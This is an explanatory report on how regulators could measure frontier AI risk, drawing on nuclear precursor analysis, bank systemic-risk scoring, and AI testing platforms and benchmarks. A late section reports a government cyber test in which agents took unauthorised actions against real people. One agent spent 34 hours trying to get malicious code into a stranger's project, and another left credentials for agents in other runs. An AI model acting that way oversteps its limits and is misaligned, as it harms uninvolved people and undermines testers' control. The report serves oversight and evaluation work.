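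The NRC bases its response on both indicators and plant inspections. Its staff grade inspection findings on the same four colours, and under the NRC's assessment rules, crossing a threshold has a similar meaning for a finding as for an indicator. A published table, the Action Matrix, sets out the response to each combination of colours a plant can receive. The NRC updates the assessments every quarter, publishes annual letters and holds a public meeting for every plant, so an operator can't negotiate a better colour in private.

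For 2022, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported that 87 of 93 reactor units were in the highest category. The other six had to resolve one or two items of low safety significance and received closer attention. Either American reactors were running well, or the thresholds had become too lenient to show differences between plants. The NRC needs evidence beyond the colours to determine which.

### Scoring a near miss by how near it came

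Some of that evidence comes from the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC established in the summer of 1979 (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). Severe damage to a reactor core is so rare that a yearly count would almost always be zero. The programme instead looks for events that could have led to core damage and calculates how close each one came to causing it.

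Analysts start from a risk model of the plant, which lists the sequences of failures that end in core damage. They mark whatever failed during the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability of failure, and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would have failed too, which is called the conditional core damage probability. Some faults, such as a pump that would not have started if needed, cause no event. For those, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC calls an event or fault a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

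In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid, and its two emergency generators must start. Each fails to start 3 times in 100, independently of the other, and if both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about 9 in 100,000, so the storm is a precursor. If one generator was already out of order, the probability rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 in 1,000, which makes the storm a significant precursor. In both cases the second generator starts and nobody outside the plant notices anything. A simple count would treat the two storms as equal, although core damage was more than thirty times as likely in the second.

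The work is selective. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and NRC staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the remaining 24, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Over the longer run, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives these totals for 1969 to 2005:

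| Conditional probability of core damage | Events and conditions above it |
|---|---|
| All those evaluated | 63,005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

With such a record, a regulator can set a goal for something that has hardly ever happened. The NRC (1999) reported a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, and 26 in 37 years averages about 0.7 a year. But each event's score depends on the risk model, so an accident sequence that the engineers left out or judged nearly impossible will hardly affect the score.

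### What the indicators missed at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed that weakness in 2002. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel's steel head, and the acid had eaten a cavity into the steel. No accident followed, but the NRC classed the case as a significant precursor. A later review of a decade with 138 precursors still listed it as the most recent significant one.

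The scram rate could not have revealed the corrosion, because corrosion does not shut a reactor down until something breaks. Until then, the plant can run without interruption and have the best possible rate. Analysts could calculate the precursor score only after somebody had found the hole, which was too late to help.

*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the industry considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that it was unlikely, because workers would detect leaking nozzles before the head suffered much damage. The NRC agreed. Two cases of boric acid corrosion had already occurred in 1987, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, which also reports that a task force judged the Davis-Besse case preventable. The task force blamed the owner for neglecting safety, and blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on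 operating experience. It also found that the NRC had not used information it already had, or could have had, in its assessments of the plant.

This was a blind spot because the relevant facts existed, but not in a form that changed an indicator's colour. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC kept its indicators, but Davis-Besse shows that a regulator also needs people whose job is to reopen the assumptions behind them, particularly an assumption that someone will notice an early symptom. AI companies make a similar assumption when they rely on monitoring to catch a misbehaving model before it does harm.

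### What bank supervisors could not see in 2008

Bank supervisors had plenty of figures in 2008, but most of them covered single institutions. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, supervisors could not readily tell which firms it owed money to or which firm would fail next. The insurer American International Group had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities to many large banks, and no authority had complete information on those contracts. Even adding up one bank's exposure to another was slow, because the same company could appear under different names in different databases.

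Governments set out to fill these gaps. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, proposed 20 improvements to the statistics, which the G20 countries took up as the Data Gaps Initiative. The US Congress created the Office of Financial Research within the Treasury in 2010, with the power to subpoena data from financial firms. Regulators also backed a worldwide 20-character identifier for companies, which shows who the parties to a contract are and has no equivalent yet for AI agents.

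The Federal Reserve now requires a quarterly systemic risk report, form FR Y-15. Its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets must file it, as must foreign banks with at least that much in assets in the United States. The form collects data that are comparable between firms and often unavailable from any other source. An AI supervisor would need data with both qualities. Developers' current usage reports contain data that are often unavailable elsewhere, but the data are not comparable between firms.

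### A score for the damage a bank's failure would do

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, scores the world's largest banks every year. Its rulebook chapter *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do to the world economy and deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail.

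Five categories count for 20% each: size, activity across borders, interconnectedness with other financial firms, complexity, and substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. They contain 13 indicators in all, such as the value of payments a bank processes. Each indicator is the bank's share of a world total:

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample

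A bank with 3% of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 on that indicator. Each category's score is the average of its indicators, mostly with equal weights, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* calculates the score of an imaginary bank, using the 12 indicators of that time. The bank has €2,000 billion of the sample's €80,000 billion in exposures, so it scores 250 for size.

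| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |

The average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. Any bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* divides the scores into buckets 100 points wide. A bank in the lowest bucket, 130 to 229, must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments weighted by risk. The requirement rises to 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% in the next three buckets and 3.5% in the fifth. A score of 283 falls in the second bucket, so the bank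 must hold an extra 1.5%.

The Committee capped the substitutability score because, when it looked at real data in 2013, it found that this category weighed more heavily than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the custody of securities. Without the cap, the imaginary bank would score 350 and have to hold 2%. But the cap also means that the bank could take over even more of the world's custody business without raising its score. The Committee has said that it wants to find an alternative that would let it remove the cap.

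A score built from shares also misses growth common to all banks. Total exposures in the sample grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that stayed at €2 trillion throughout would have seen its size score fall from 302 to 178, although its failure would do just as much damage. If every bank doubled its exposures, no score would change. The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the opposite weakness, since it covers more and more models as the field grows.

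American regulators use both approaches. Each US G-SIB calculates a Basel-style score and a second score with fixed multipliers, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. The second score also replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term borrowing. Fixed multipliers need updating, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting them every year for growth and inflation. Six US banks face higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under Basel's (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

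Supervisors may overrule the formula, but only in rare cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger arguments to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign authorities need stronger arguments to raise it. This guards against countries favouring their own banks, and AI regulators might want to adopt a similar rule if their country has a leading AI developer.

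The process is slow. The Committee's 2025 scores used balance sheets from the end of 2024, which banks supplied and national authorities validated (Basel Committee, 2025). The buffers for the 29 banks on the 2026 list apply only from January 2028 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Two years between measurement and consequence may be tolerable for a bank whose business changes gradually, but an AI company could replace its leading model several times in that period.

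### How banks trim their year-end figures

Banks report most of these indicators as of the last day of the year, so a bank slightly above a bucket's lower threshold can cut its business in late December and rebuild it in January. This practice is called window dressing.

A slightly lower score can reduce a bank's required capital by billions of euros. A bank with a score of 232 is three points above the top of the lowest bucket. Over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that banks trade directly with one another, make up 6.67% of the score. To lose three points overall, the bank must lower its derivatives score by 45 points, which is 0.45% of the sample's total. That total was €716 trillion at the end of 2024, so the bank must shed contracts with a face value of about €3.2 trillion. Face value is used only to calculate payments and is far larger than the money at risk. If the bank has risk-weighted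 assets of €500 billion, moving to the lowest bucket reduces its required capital by €2.5 billion.

For years researchers could see activity shrink in December but could not tell why, since holidays and several other rules that use year-end figures could also explain it. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separated the causes by comparing banks near the edge of a bucket with banks in the middle. Holidays affect both groups, but a bank near an edge gains much more from a small cut. The paper used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 large banks, which accounted for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Before the extra capital requirements took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved broadly alike at year end. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more.

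The effect came to about €30 trillion, or 5% of the world's total, and accounted for roughly half of the year-end drop. That is a large distortion for an indicator that makes up a fifteenth of the score. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term secured lending, suggested a similar effect but was weaker, and the study presents it cautiously.

Window dressing defeats the purpose of the score. Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates for neighbouring quarters. According to Naylor and colleagues' summary of the results, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than they would have had without window dressing, and three avoided the list altogether. Window dressing also disrupts markets, because clients find it harder to trade when their banks deliberately cut their activity.

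Goodhart's law predicts this kind of response whenever a figure costs money, but this figure was easy to manipulate because its thresholds are abrupt and its measuring date is public. An average over the year would be much harder to manipulate. Naylor and colleagues cite evidence from another bank rule, which limits borrowing relative to capital. EU banks could report their position on the last day of the quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter end significantly more than banks in those countries.

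Finadium, a research firm, reported on a Basel consultation about using yearly averages for the G-SIB score. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed averages for certain indicators, along with smaller steps between surcharges. By December 2026, it was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Averages require more reporting, but there is also pressure to reduce it. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that a Basel change raising the size limit to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from publishing their indicators.

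An AI regulator that tests models on announced dates, or asks for one figure at the end of each quarter, should expect the same behaviour. Random test dates and monthly averages would cost more, but including them from the start is cheaper than adding them after ten years.

### Can market prices warn earlier?

Share prices change every day and no bank can tidy them up for a reporting date. The economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle used them to build SRISK, an estimate of the capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. The formula is:

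SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the bank's debt and W is the market value of its shares. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of that value the bank would probably lose in the crisis. One common version defines the crisis as a 40% fall in the market over six months. The last term, k, is the fraction of its assets that a bank should hold as capital, usually 8%. After the crisis the shares are worth W × (1 − LRMES), and SRISK is the capital the bank then needs minus the capital it has left.

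A bank might have debts of €900 billion and shares worth €100 billion that would lose half their value in a crisis. It would then have €50 billion of capital and total assets of €950 billion. To hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, it would need €76 billion, so its SRISK, the capital shortfall, is €26 billion. The sum of all banks' positive SRISK figures is an estimate of what a rescue might cost.

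Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK already ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the largest risks in early 2005, more than three years before the crisis peaked. That is impressive, but they already knew how the crisis had turned out when they built the measure. An early high rank also does not show when a firm will get into trouble or how many other highly ranked firms survived.

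Sceptics doubt the level of SRISK more than its ranking of banks. In a boom, investors might value the same bank at €160 billion and expect it to lose only 40% of that value in a crisis. With the same debts, its SRISK falls from €26 billion to about −€16 billion, an apparent surplus. If prices are too optimistic before a crisis, SRISK will be low when a warning would be most useful and will rise once investors are already frightened. The Basel Committee considered model-based measures for its score but rejected them, and a footnote to its 2019 rules described them as at a very early stage and possibly not robust. It seems reasonable to use SRISK to identify fragile banks, but not to predict when a crisis will come.

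The Basel score gives no such warning either, because it leaves out the likelihood of failure. Credit Suisse was on the list until 2023, when it collapsed and was taken over by its rival UBS. Its place on the list correctly showed that its failure would matter, but could not show that it was about to fail. Supervisors need both kinds of information, and an AI authority would likewise need both user numbers and hacking scores.

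### Which of the conditions frontier AI lacks

Nuclear and banking supervisors both needed a way to connect their indicators to failure. Nuclear engineers have physical models in which each pump and generator has a known failure rate. Bank supervisors have no model of that quality, but accounting rules give debts and payments the same meaning in every bank. Frontier AI has no accepted way to convert a score on hacking tasks into a probability of damage, and companies have no shared definition of a misuse attempt or an hour of agent work.

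AI regulators also lack long data series. The NRC could set a threshold at the worst 5% because it had many similar reactors with years of operation behind them. With ten frontier developers, 5% would be less than one company. The models also change so quickly that last year's rate may describe a product no longer on sale. Long series will build up only if authorities settle on definitions soon and keep them, because figures measured in different units each year can't be joined into one series.

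Developers already have to give authorities some incident reports and risk summaries. Form FR Y-15, by contrast, collects the same figures from every firm, with the same denominators, at fixed intervals. Legislators, or a regulator that already has the power to demand data, could require this kind of reporting from AI developers without any scientific advance.

Fixed responses are also mostly missing. Crossing 10^25 FLOP does trigger set legal duties, but each developer still decides when a model is too dangerous to release. An authority could write its own responses now, but it might attach a severe penalty to a poor indicator. To avoid this, it could follow the example of the NRC's empty boxes by setting a first threshold that marks unusual results and leads to questions and inspections, and leaving the higher thresholds blank until there are data to support them. By that standard, the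 threshold of 0.5 on the sheet for agents is defensible as a reason to request logs, but there are not yet enough data to justify cutting off a company's agents at the threshold of 2.

The Basel approach also avoids a difficult step, because regulators can measure the damage a failure would do without predicting the failure. They could apply it to AI by scoring each model on its share of total use in hospitals, banks, software and public services, where many organisations may depend on the same few models. The calculation would be no harder than it is for banks, but the totals do not exist because no authority requires every large developer and host to report usage.

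## Testing platforms for dangerous capability and behaviour

Usage totals would show an authority which models hospitals and banks depend on, but not what malicious users could do with those models or how the models tend to behave on their own. Learning that requires testing them, and retesting them whenever the developer changes them. A testing platform consists of private test items, software that runs them, simulated environments for a model to act in, a grading method, and human results for comparison.

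### What a platform consists of

To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, a regulator first needs a test item, which is a written task with a starting position and a definition of success. The item should be private, because a model may have seen a published one during training, and its score would then partly reflect memory. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's technical report, which confirms that GPT-4's training included data from two widely used mathematics tests. Testing can also expose private items, because every question sent through the developer's ordinary service passes through the developer's servers. A regulator using that service needs either an agreement that the developer will not keep the records or a steady supply of new items.

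The harness is the software that gives each test item to the model, lets it use tools, records what it does and passes the result to a grader. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department, published its harness, Inspect, in 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of items, a procedure for working on them (anything from a single reply to a long session with tools) and a scoring rule. Anyone can use Inspect, so two authorities can run the same test with the same settings.

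The number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools provided can decide the result of a test. If a model breaks into a network on 5% of its attempts, a regulator who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A criminal who can try twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A test report should therefore give these settings as well as the score.

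The platform also needs a simulated hospital, because nobody should run this test on a real one. AISI measures how far a model gets through a multi-step intrusion on cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A range is useful as a leading indicator because it measures partial progress. A model that used to fail at the third step and now fails at the eighth has become more dangerous, but a pass-or-fail test would give both versions zero.

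Grading is simple in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the designers hide a piece of text in the network and the model either finds it or doesn't. Long written answers need a human grader or a second model with a marking guide. To check such graders, evaluators often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

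If two graders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If nearly all the answers are harmless, the graders might agree on 85% by chance, and the same 90% gives a kappa of only 0.33.

Even a well-graded score needs a human baseline. If practising virologists get 25% on a virology test, a model that gets 45% has outperformed them, though its score could look like a failure without that comparison (both figures are invented). An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. One group works with the model, another works without it, and the evaluators compare the two groups' progress.

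The platform then has to run the same items on every new version. Suppose the old version completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the new one completes 50. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07, so the 95% range for the change is about −4 to +24 percentage points. The authority could not yet claim that the model had improved. Running each task several times and comparing the versions task by task would narrow the range.

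### What governments have built and bought

AISI buys some of its tests from outside. Contracts Finder (2025), a British government register, lists a £2.3 million contract, running from October 2024 to March 2025, to administer a fund for external evaluations. Its purpose was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records another contract from July 2025, for which the institute received 18 bids, which suggests that authorities can find suppliers when they want to buy tests.

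The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held the NIST workshops on monitoring, also buys tests. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that assesses biological threats, says the center gave it an award for biological evaluations but does not describe what it delivered.

The EU chose to have contractors build most of its platform. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission invited bids in May 2025 for technical help with assessing systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* values the contract at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. The first four lots each cover one of the four risks specified in the Code of Practice, the fifth covers sociotechnical risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

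The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets much the same tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They must develop risk scenarios and thresholds with the AI Office, build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template, brief the office regularly, and carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies on demand. If the contractors deliver all this, the AI Office will have nearly every part of a testing platform.

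The budget is modest. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post encouraging organisations to bid, lists €1.8 million for weapons, €2 million for cyber, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for manipulation, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots. Six organisations share the weapons work over three years. If their contract is worth the full amount, each receives an average of €100,000 a year to cover specialists, studies with human participants and computing.

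Outsiders cannot easily tell what the tender has delivered. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), an announcement by staff at the research organisation FAR.AI, names the winners of the weapons lot and lists what they will do. SecureBio, one of the partners, plans to contribute its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests where coverage is poor, and compare models with human experts. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical lot, which started with a meeting in January and runs until the end of 2028. These announcements date from the start of the work, and none reports a finished test or a result.

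The Commission has a good reason to keep the test items private. But the rest is private too, so an outsider cannot tell whether a contract is late or confidential. The AI Office could publish how many tests are ready, which risks they cover, how experts scored and how well the graders agreed, without revealing the questions.

The office has some testing experience of its own. It was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests of agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, almost a year after the Code's publication, the office was still asking experts how independent testers working on a developer's behalf should be and what qualifications they should have.

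### What popular benchmarks leave out

An authority that can't wait until 2028 might turn to public benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Prandi and colleagues examined whether these would meet the EU's needs. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers, selected five benchmarks mentioned in them, and added a newer, harder one. They then used a language model to sort all 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. On a sample of 597 questions labelled by hand, the model's agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

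| What a question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
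| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The best-known finding is that none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can copy itself or hide its actions from the people supervising it. A developer could therefore report excellent results on all six without providing evidence about either capability.

Some of the large numbers are not reassuring either. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate anyone. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, even though a model that gets the date of a treaty wrong has not shown a tendency to invent things.

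The gap partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, and their six benchmarks do not include a SecureBio test that is listed in their own survey and used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Including that test would presumably have raised the figure of 17. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists. The study therefore shows a gap in the evidence companies most often publish, not necessarily in everything they test. This distinction matters little in practice to a regulator that cannot see the confidential results.

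### A letter grade for systemic risk

A year later, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from public benchmarks. Their Systemic Risk Index, built on Inspect, draws 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and assigns each to one of the Code's four risks. It scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and gives letter grades from F− to A+.

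The published questions may be in models' training data, so answers to the original wording do not count towards the score. The pipeline tests the model on each question under five altered conditions. It rewords the question, changes its tone, frames it differently, asks the model to reconsider its first answer, or places the request in an invented work setting with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to complete the task.

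The dashboard can display either the average over these conditions or the worst case, for which each question counts only with its lowest score. Every model does worse on the second measure, by 14.8 to 36.6 points. These are four of the 18:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
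| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

The last three are practically equal on average, but a user who rewords a refused request would have more success with Llama than with the other two. For a regulator concerned about persistent criminals, the worst-case figure is more informative than the average.

However, some of the fall results simply from testing under several conditions. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, independently under each of five conditions, would average 90 but have a worst-case score of 100 × 0.9⁵, or 59. With ten conditions, its worst-case score would be 35, though the model would be no less safe. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested under the same number of conditions.

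The models' scores differed more in the invented work settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69 on the altered questions and 52 in the work settings, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85 to 91. A test with only single questions would not have shown most of that difference.

Users can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a separate index of general capability, and w is the weight on a slider, then:

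score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A hypothetical model that behaved safely in every test (s = 100) and is highly capable (c = 60) scores √(100 × 40) = 63.2 at w = 0.5. A much weaker model (c = 20) that behaved safely only half the time (s = 50) gets the same score, √(50 × 80) = 63.2, and both receive a B−. With the slider at 0, the first model scores 100 and the second 50. At 1, behaviour no longer counts, so the first model's score falls to 40 and the second's rises to 80.

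That B− is hard to interpret because the two models need different responses. An authority would want the first protected against theft and misuse, and the second's behaviour repaired. Capability matters, since a model that complies with every request for malware may do little damage if it writes malware badly, but it should be reported as a separate figure. The slider at least shows users how much the ranking depends on a choice that no measurement can settle. A regulator should go further and report danger and protection separately, as the paired risk and control indicators do.

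The evidence behind the grades is uneven. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded responses wherever a benchmark had no fixed answer. Their agreement with human graders (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79) was close to the agreement between the humans (0.82). But the human check covered only about 95 responses, five of them on loss of control. The graders also come from the two companies whose models have the best scores, so an authority would want to rule out favouritism. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

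Emmerson and colleagues then asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Real understanding may be lower still, because the volunteers were a small convenience sample and the answers are self-reports. A single letter grade could easily lead an official to read a B+ as "safe enough to release", although Emmerson and colleagues state that the index does not certify any model as safe or compliant.

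### Ten runs out of 122

Governments' own tests of agents also produce figures that are easy to misread. In August 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face breach, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (Willison, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

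Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, an analyst can calculate a 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 10/122, n = 122 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. If the institute repeated the exercise under the same conditions, a result of 6 or 15 runs would not be very surprising.

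The calculation counts runs rather than actions because the 19 actions are not independent. According to The Hacker News, most of them belonged to a few connected chains of behaviour, largely carried out by one agent. The runs may not be fully independent either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that left its account details in a public place so that agents in other runs could find and use them. If such links reduced the 122 runs to the equivalent of 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 18%.

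The pooled figure also hides a large difference between models. Of the seven models tested, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 rate at nine runs in 43, or 21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%. The six other models together had one such run in 79, or 1.3%, with an interval of 0.2% to 6.8%. The pooled 8.2% therefore does not describe any one model, and it depends on how often the institute ran Mythos 5. The separate rates are not a fair comparison either, because the institute's report does not establish that it tested the models under matching conditions.

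These percentages measure what the models could do under test conditions, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. The institute told the agents to hack, gave them open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. Most customers don't ask a model to hack, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* points out that neither model is commercially available in the form tested.

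The result would be badly misleading if converted into the unit on the sheet for agents. If every run had lasted ten hours (an invented figure) and each of the ten runs counted as one episode, the rate would be 10 episodes in 1,220 agent-hours, or about 8,200 per million. That is more than 16,000 times the sheet's first threshold of 0.5. An authority that shut down a company on this basis would be punishing it for the testers' instructions. Still, the result shows that at least one model will sometimes attack people outside its task, which is a reason to look for the same behaviour in deployment logs.

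The incident also exposed a weakness in the platform. The institute noticed the incident only when its security monitoring flagged a connection to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It then stopped the evaluations within about an hour. iTnews reports that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network access, and has searched about 40,000 older test transcripts. In October, AISI (2026) stated the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An authority building its own platform would do well to adopt that principle before it first tests an agent, since it can hardly demand containment from developers if it doesn't practise it.

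### What a clean result is worth

Many safety tests end without a failure, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from asking how high the true rate p could be before a clean result became implausible. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. (The sheet for agents used 3.7 instead of 3, because a two-sided 95% range leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.)

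If all 122 of the institute's runs had been clean, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 2.5%. A tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, and about three million to show that it occurs in fewer than one in a million. That many runs are impractical when each takes many hours. These tests can reveal common failures but cannot rule out rare ones, however good the test items are.

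Splitting the runs between models makes the problem worse. If the 79 runs without Mythos 5 were spread evenly over the six other models, each had about 13. The shortcut is slightly too high for so few runs, but the exact upper limit after 13 clean runs is still 21%, the same as the rate observed for Mythos 5. Thirteen clean runs would therefore be weak evidence that a model has a lower incident rate than Mythos 5.

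A regulator can choose the number of test runs based on the failure rate at which it would act. If that rate is 1%, 43 runs are too few, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 65% chance (0.99⁴³) of completing all of them without a failure. The regulator should require 300 runs, which reduces that chance to about 5%.

### When models outgrow the test

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one version of a model completes 39 of 40 hacking tasks and the next completes all 40, the score barely changes, although the second version may be able to do far harder tasks that the test doesn't include. A saturated test is especially misleading as a leading indicator, because scores level off while the danger grows, and officials could easily mistake this for good news.

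METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This figure, called the time horizon, is not capped at 100% as a percentage score is, so it can keep rising until it reaches the length of the longest tasks in the set.

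A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the estimate is near that ceiling. Suppose the longest tasks take a person eight hours, and a model completes 90% of the one-hour tasks and 15 of 20 eight-hour tasks, or 75%. The task length at which the model would succeed half the time is beyond anything in the test, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. The usual logistic curve assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time tasks become eight times longer. Here they fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at eight hours, so they would reach even odds at 64 hours. If the model completes just one more of the eight-hour tasks, 16 of 20, the same calculation gives about 280 hours, more than four times the first estimate.

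In that case, an evaluator should report only that the horizon exceeds eight hours. Regulators should make "above the range of the test" a threshold that commits them to commissioning harder tasks and, in the meantime, treating the model as if it had passed the next tier. Otherwise the most capable models would be the only ones without a usable score.

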